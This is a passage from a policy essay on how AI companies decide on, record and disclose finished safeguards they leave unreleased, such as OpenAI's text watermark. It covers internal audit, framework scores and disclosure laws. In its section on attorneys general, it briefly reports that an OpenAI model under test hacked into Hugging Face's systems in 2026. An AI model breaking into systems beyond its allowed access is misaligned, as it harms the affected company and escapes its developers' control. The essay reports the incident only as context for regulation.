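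*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes extra oversight for another kind of decision that outsiders rarely see, a company's internal use of advanced models. It recommends a board and a separate team to supervise these decisions and enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review. Shelved safeguards would benefit from a similar combination, since a board that meets occasionally can't keep track of every tool.

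Some companies also appoint outside experts to an ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that such a board could review releases, advise the directors and give whistleblowers someone to talk to. But it usually can't force the directors to do anything, and its influence depends largely on whether its decisions are binding.

In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board for policing technology. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, which in effect ended the board after three years. The members had been independent enough to object in public, but evidently no rule required Axon to wait for their opinion. Axon put the plan on hold amid the criticism, so the threat of bad publicity had more effect than the board's formal role.

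### Internal audit

Any of these rules can fall out of use without anyone noticing, so internal auditors could check whether people still follow them. An internal audit team is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Schuett explains that a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of audit in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), or the company's governance, which includes release gates, escalation and the power to override a decision. Governance audits cost the least and stay valid the longest, because decision rights change more slowly than models.

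Gomez and colleagues focus on catastrophic risks, but the same auditors could easily cover shelved safeguards. Once a year they could pick ten finished tools at random and check that each has an owner, a record and either a release or a refusal that hasn't expired. If a company had finished 40 tools and made no decision on eight, a sample of ten would include at least one of the eight about 92% of the time. The auditors should draw the sample from engineering records, since a list from the product team might leave out the undecided tools.

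Schuett identifies three main weaknesses of internal audit. It slows people down, senior managers can find informal ways to influence it, and its value depends on the ability of individual auditors, few of whom know much about AI. Gomez and colleagues add that auditors who see technical details may increase the risk of a leak. This should be a small problem for shelved safeguards, because an auditor doesn't need a watermark's secret key to find out whether anyone has decided to use the watermark.

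Some evidence suggests that internal audit helps. Schuett's 2022 paper cites a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing the actual risk.

### What companies have promised

AI companies have adopted few of these arrangements in writing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process each count for a quarter of the total.

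Each criterion has a scale from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Wording such as "we may" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more checked all the results for consistency.

The table shows the overall and governance scores, along with four of the governance criteria. To score well on release protocols, a framework must clearly describe how the company makes its main development and deployment decisions and on what basis. To score well on the management risk committee criterion, it must designate a group of executives to decide on risk. The last two criteria concern an internal audit function that reviews risks and controls, and a board committee that oversees risk decisions.

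| Company | Overall | Governance | Release protocols | Management risk committee | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 75% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 75% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
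| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 75% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most companies describe how they decide on a release, but few say who checks the decision. Ten of the 12 companies score at least 50% on release protocols, while nine score zero for a management risk committee and seven score zero for internal audit. OpenAI scores zero for a management risk committee because its Safety Advisory Group only advises, though the group earns 90% on a separate criterion for advisory committees.

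Low scores don't always mean that a company lacks the function. Schuett noted in 2022 that the big technology companies all seemed to have internal auditors, though the auditors often neglected AI's risks to society. Amazon's zero therefore shows only that its framework gives internal auditors no role. High scores can also be misleading, since a company may not keep its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has the top score for a management committee, but SaferAI helped write its framework.

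Some of these scores are out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, but a third version, issued in February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause development even if competitors did not. Anthropic publicly explained that change at length. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the assessment without clearly justifying the changes, and both lost points. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three review councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and xAI changed many instances of "would" to "may". The evaluation doesn't cover OpenAI's separate governance document of May 2026.

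Even a perfect score would prove little about shelved safeguards, because none of the criteria covers what happens to a finished tool that no launch depends on.

### A decision record for OpenAI's watermark

A short record could have changed the discussion of OpenAI's text watermark. The example below is invented, but OpenAI could have known everything in it by August 2023, when the tool was apparently ready.

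| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and tool | 15 August 2023. Text watermark for ChatGPT, with a detector |
| Owner and deadline | One named executive, who must decide by 15 November 2023 |
| Reasons to release | In an April survey, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. OpenAI has had no public text detector since it withdrew its classifier in July. In theory, a watermark need not make the writing worse |
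| Reasons to refuse | In April, 69% of surveyed ChatGPT users expected false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Translation, or rewording by another AI, removes the mark |
| Accuracy | Detection and false positive rates for short and long texts, before and after editing (to be copied from the test reports) |
| Not yet known | Whether the finished system affects quality, how many users would really leave, how teachers would treat a flag |
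| Options | Mark all text and open the detector to schools; mark all text but give the detector only to researchers; run a trial on some of the traffic; refuse |
| Dissent | Each objection, in the objector's own words |
| Decision and reasons | For the owner to complete |
| What would change the decision | The result of a quality test, due by 1 October; a watermark from a large rival; the results of any trial |

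The accuracy entry has no figures because press reports don't give a date for the document in which OpenAI put the tool's effectiveness at 99.9%. The concern about non-native English writers is missing because OpenAI first raised it publicly in 2024, and outsiders don't know when the company began researching it.

Until 2024, OpenAI hadn't tested whether the watermark affected quality, although this gap was obvious a year earlier. Listing the gap on this form with a date would have made someone responsible for the test. The owner would also have had to decide whether users feared the watermark itself or teachers using a detector. If they mostly feared the detector, OpenAI could have watermarked the text and given the detector only to researchers, though schools would then have gained little.

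The last entry might have made the most difference. The survey's most damaging result assumed that a competitor would have no watermark, so the owner needed to know as soon as any competitor adopted one. Under this record, the owner would have had to review the decision when Google announced a watermark for Gemini in May 2024, weeks before OpenAI's June discussion.

An owner could have answered every question and still refused to release the mechanism, perhaps because a mark that anyone could remove did not seem worth losing users over. But colleagues who disagreed would have known whom to persuade and what evidence to bring. A record written in 2023 would probably have missed some of these questions, because it is easier to see now which ones mattered.

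### Bad tools, paperwork and overrides

A careless release default would put more tools like OpenAI's inaccurate 2023 classifier into schools. A pass mark would have stopped the classifier, and a trial would have limited the harm. The company also has to decide who may refuse a release. If any of five reviewers can block it, the default again requires everyone's approval. It is better to let only the owner refuse, while the others record their dissent.

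Schuett worries that staff may comply only superficially with safety frameworks, and the same can happen with release records. A half-page form for each finished tool is a small burden for a large company, but people will fill it in carelessly if nobody reads it. Auditing a sample of the forms each year is therefore more important than how the form is designed.

The legal risk is more serious. New Mexico used Meta's internal messages against the company in court, and a lawyer might reasonably advise executives not to write down why they refused a safeguard. But Meta's staff wrote about the refusal anyway. Without a record of its reasons, a company may have to defend itself against scattered messages from people who weren't present for the decision. Meta's complaint that the state was cherry-picking would be more persuasive if the company could produce a full account written at the time. Whether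 a record helps or hurts a company depends on how good its reasons were. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that the legal exposure created by published commitments reflects the accountability those commitments are meant to provide.

Lawyers could still weaken the practice by rewriting each entry until it contains no useful information, or by trying to keep the records confidential as legal advice. Directors and auditors could still read confidential records, but outsiders could not, so only internal accountability would remain.

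A chief executive can override any committee that doesn't control the chief executive's job. These rules wouldn't have stopped Griffin from launching Discovery, and they wouldn't stop an AI company's chief executive from refusing to release a watermark. They can only make the executive do so openly, against written advice, and explain the decision to directors who might object. This restrains the executive if the company's board is willing and able to dismiss its chief executive. At Meta, where Zuckerberg could replace the directors, only people outside the company can impose consequences, and only if they learn of the decision.

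## How outsiders find out about a shelved safeguard

Outsiders learned about OpenAI's text watermark only through a leak to the Wall Street Journal, and no law required OpenAI to disclose it. Since then, California, New York and the EU have introduced disclosure rules for AI developers, and two state attorneys general have attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. A simple test of these rules and conditions is whether they would have revealed the watermark if they had been in force in late 2023.

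### Leaks and whistleblowers

A leak can work quickly, as it did with the watermark and with Facebook's withheld report on popular posts, but it can't compel a company to do anything. Leaks also depend on insiders willing to take a risk, and in 2023 OpenAI's former staff had a good reason to keep quiet, because the company's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the vested shares of people who criticised it. OpenAI dropped those terms in May 2024, after the news site Vox reported them.

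Whistleblower laws protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. In 2023, California's general whistleblower law protected employees who told the authorities about a suspected breach of the law. But OpenAI broke no law by leaving a watermark unreleased, so the law would have done little to protect an employee who wanted to report it.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, bars AI developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear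 and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

These protections are strong but cover only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) welcomes the secure channel for concerns but finds the law inadequate. An engineer on the watermark project would probably not have been covered, and a watermark for essays has little to do with catastrophic risk.

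### Courts and attorneys general

In a lawsuit, each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents that aren't legally privileged. New Mexico's case against Meta, for example, revealed the staff messages about parental controls. But someone must first bring a claim to which the documents are relevant. A teacher who received an essay written by ChatGPT had no obvious claim against OpenAI, and the writers who sued the company in 2023 objected mainly to its use of their books for training. Courts can also keep documents under seal.

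Attorneys general can demand documents before they sue anyone. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena in August. According to Gizmodo, it demanded all documents about the hack and full details of the safety measures OpenAI had used in training. *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* (The Next Web) explains that OpenAI also had to list anything it withheld as privileged and swear that it had concealed nothing, although the subpoena stated no penalty. California served its own subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

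Such a demand could easily have uncovered the watermark, but an investigator has to know what to ask for. The states had the Hugging Face hack to investigate, but shelving a tool causes no such incident. The US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI a long list of questions in July 2023, mainly about data security and false statements about real people. Even if an answer had mentioned the watermark, it would have gone to the commission's staff, not the public.

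OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring gave two attorneys general a more lasting role. They could review it because a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and OpenAI must now give them advance notice of significant changes to its governance. The terms also let the Safety and Security Committee halt a release, and they require the for-profit company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. The committee's chair sits on the non-profit's board but not the company's, and may observe the company's board meetings.

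None of these conditions requires OpenAI to list its unreleased safeguards. A committee with this access could have found out about the watermark in 2023 by asking staff what they had finished, but it would have had no duty to publish the answer. California may ask more questions informally. *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Hu and Dastin, 2026) reports that the state has told OpenAI of its "ongoing interest" in the safety of the company's products.

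### What the new laws require

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have stricter duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they launch a new model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

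The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Passing off ChatGPT's text as one's own falls far short of this definition. According to the state, even the Hugging Face hack did not meet the Act's threshold for an incident report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

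SB 53 would probably not have applied to OpenAI at all in 2023. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the law's threshold, and the company's 2022 revenue was far below $500 million. But a company large enough to be covered could have had the same watermark and complied fully without mentioning it.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version does not protect whistleblowers or require outside audits. The act would not have revealed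 the watermark either, but it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which might allow more detailed reporting later.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is separate from its code on marking AI content. According to METR, which evaluates AI models, the general-purpose code's safety chapter applies to signatories including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign. The chapter covers models that pose systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk, so GPT-4 would have qualified.

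Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they launch it, describing its risks and the safeguards in place. They must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code's examples of safeguards include tools that help other people reduce a risk, which fairly describes a watermark detector. This chapter therefore comes closest to covering the watermark. But OpenAI could still have left the watermark out of its report, because the report only has to describe safeguards the company uses. The AI Office can request more information, but it too would have had to know what to ask.

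| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
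| EU code's safety chapter | Duties under the AI Act since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports the New York fines and notes that the amendments cut them from $10 million and $30 million.

### Child-safety tools

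Most child-safety tools also fall outside SB 53, because a chatbot usually harms children one at a time. If Meta had finished its parental controls in 2024 and shelved them, the Act would not have required the company to disclose that. The Act would not clearly cover the self-harm detector described in the Raine family's complaint either.

The EU code goes somewhat further. Under the code, a serious incident can be a single death or serious harm to one person's health, and the provider's report should analyse the causes, including any safeguards that failed. In a case like Raine, that analysis might reveal, though only after the death, that the company had a detector it had not connected to any response.

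A separate California law on companion chatbots requires operators to publish how they respond to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Even these reports cover the measures a company has put in place, so a company could leave a better tool unused without mentioning it.

### What companies volunteer

Voluntary reports have the same gap. In July 2023, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House they would develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and visual content, but the promise didn't cover text.

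OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how a company can answer a direct question without disclosing a shelved tool. The G7 countries created the questionnaire for AI developers, and one question is whether the organisation uses watermarks or other ways to identify AI content. OpenAI listed metadata for images and video, an audio watermark and a visible video watermark. It didn't mention its text watermark, which was accurate because it wasn't using one. But another question is how the company invests in provenance research, and OpenAI responded by referring back to its earlier answer. Readers in April 2025 could spot the omission because the Journal had already revealed the tool, whereas readers in 2023 would have had no reason to suspect one.

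### Federal pre-emption and changes in California

Congress could override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*), but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. In June 2026 two members of the House proposed suspending state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft in September would also override them and give the federal government power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

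Neither draft had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state rules to survive the midterm elections. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that the patchwork has grown because Illinois has passed a similar law.

California may soon require more. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom's office published recommendations for state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom had already signed two laws to set up independent verification and a register of AI auditors. His office's summary of the recommendations concerns dangerous models and doesn't mention unused safeguards, but an auditor already inside a company could easily ask about them.

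*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence that can guide later policy. The omission of unused safeguards matters for that purpose, because legislators can't judge whether to require a tool they don't know exists.

### Do companies obey disclosure duties?

An AI company may prefer not to mention a safeguard it has shelved, much as the sponsor of a clinical trial may prefer not to report a disappointing result. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of completion.

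DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) measured compliance in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, published in The Lancet. They downloaded the register every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and identified 4,209 trials whose results were legally due. Of these, 1,722 (41%) had reported on time. By September 2019, 2,686 (64%) had reported and 1,523 had not. The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 days over the legal limit, and compliance had not improved since July 2018.

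Weak enforcement is a likely reason. The government could seek fines of more than $10,000 a day, so a trial that was a year late could in theory have cost its sponsor over $3.6 million. The government had not fined anyone when DeVito and colleagues published their study. The Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator, issued its first formal notice of non-compliance only in April 2021.

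The study doesn't show that the duty to report was useless, because it had no comparison group of similar trials without one. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study, found that only 13% of trials completed between 2008 and 2012 had reported within a year, when the rules were less clear. The rise to 41% suggests that clearer rules and public attention helped, although the two studies selected trials in different ways.

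AI companies might comply better than the average trial sponsor. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of complying were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for universities and other non-commercial sponsors outside the US government. The odds were also much higher for sponsors that ran many trials. Leading AI companies are large, have plenty of lawyers and are few enough for a regulator to watch closely.

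A duty to disclose shelved safeguards would be much harder to enforce than the duty to report clinical trial results. Sponsors must register a trial around the time it begins, and it has a completion date, so anyone can count the missing results. DeVito's group ran a public website that named late sponsors. Nobody outside an AI company has a list of its safeguards or knows when they are finished. A company that ignored a disclosure duty might never be caught, and the recorded compliance rate could look excellent because it would leave out the hidden safeguards.

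A workable duty would therefore have to start before a tool is finished, for example by requiring companies to register each major safeguard when testing begins. The clinical trial figures suggest that a duty may be ignored if nobody enforces it, but they can't predict what share of AI companies would comply.

### The case against a disclosure duty

Requiring companies to disclose unreleased safeguards could help the people those safeguards are meant to stop. If a company revealed that its watermark failed when someone changed a quarter of the words, cheats would know how much to edit. For some tools, such as a hidden monitor that detects people seeking help with weapons, even revealing that the tool exists could be harmful.

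Much of this risk is avoidable, because a useful disclosure can be short. It could give the tool's purpose, the date it passed its tests, and whether the company has released it, decided not to, or not yet decided. SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The same approach could work for safeguard disclosures, and a company could report the most sensitive safeguards to a regulator in confidence.

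Disclosure might also discourage companies from building safeguards. Suppose a tool costs 2 units to build, has a 30% chance of release, and is worth 10 units to the company if released. Its expected value is 3, which exceeds the cost, so the company builds it. If revealing a shelved tool would cost the company 2 units in bad publicity, the expected cost rises to 3.4 (2 plus 70% of 2), which is more than the tool's expected value, so the company doesn't build it. A confidential report that cost the company 0.5 units would lower the expected cost to 2.35, and the tool would be worth building again.

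The duty might also raise the chance of release, because managers would have to defend leaving a good tool unused. If that chance rose to 50%, the expected value would be 5 and the expected loss with full publicity would be only 3. So the argument depends on whether disclosure changes release decisions more than it deters people from building tools. Nobody has measured either effect in an AI company. The deterrent is probably strongest for speculative research, which is a good reason to apply the duty only to tools that have reached launch review.

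A third objection is that staff may stop putting their disagreements in writing. Alabama's subpoena asked OpenAI for the names of anyone who had raised concerns about the training before the Hugging Face hack. An engineer who reads about that request could reasonably decide to raise the next concern in person, which would make internal decision records less useful.

A disclosure form could avoid adding to this problem by describing the objections without naming the objectors. It can't remove the problem, because attorneys general and courts can demand the underlying documents with or without a disclosure duty. Stronger protection against retaliation for all staff, not only those who work on catastrophic risk, would help more.

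Confidential reporting addresses several of these objections, but a regulator may lack the staff to read the reports or the power to act on them, and the public learns nothing. California's system for reporting incidents offers a partial remedy. Companies report to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and from January 2027 the office must publish anonymised totals each year. If companies reported safeguards the same way, the totals would show how many they had finished and how many of those they had not released, so outsiders could tell whether shelving is common.

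Confidentiality could also expire unless the company shows that publication would still help attackers. If OpenAI had filed a report in August 2023, a two-year limit would have made it public in August 2025, a year after the leak. With a one-year limit, the public would have learned about the watermark at about the same time as it did from the Journal, but a regulator would have known from the start.
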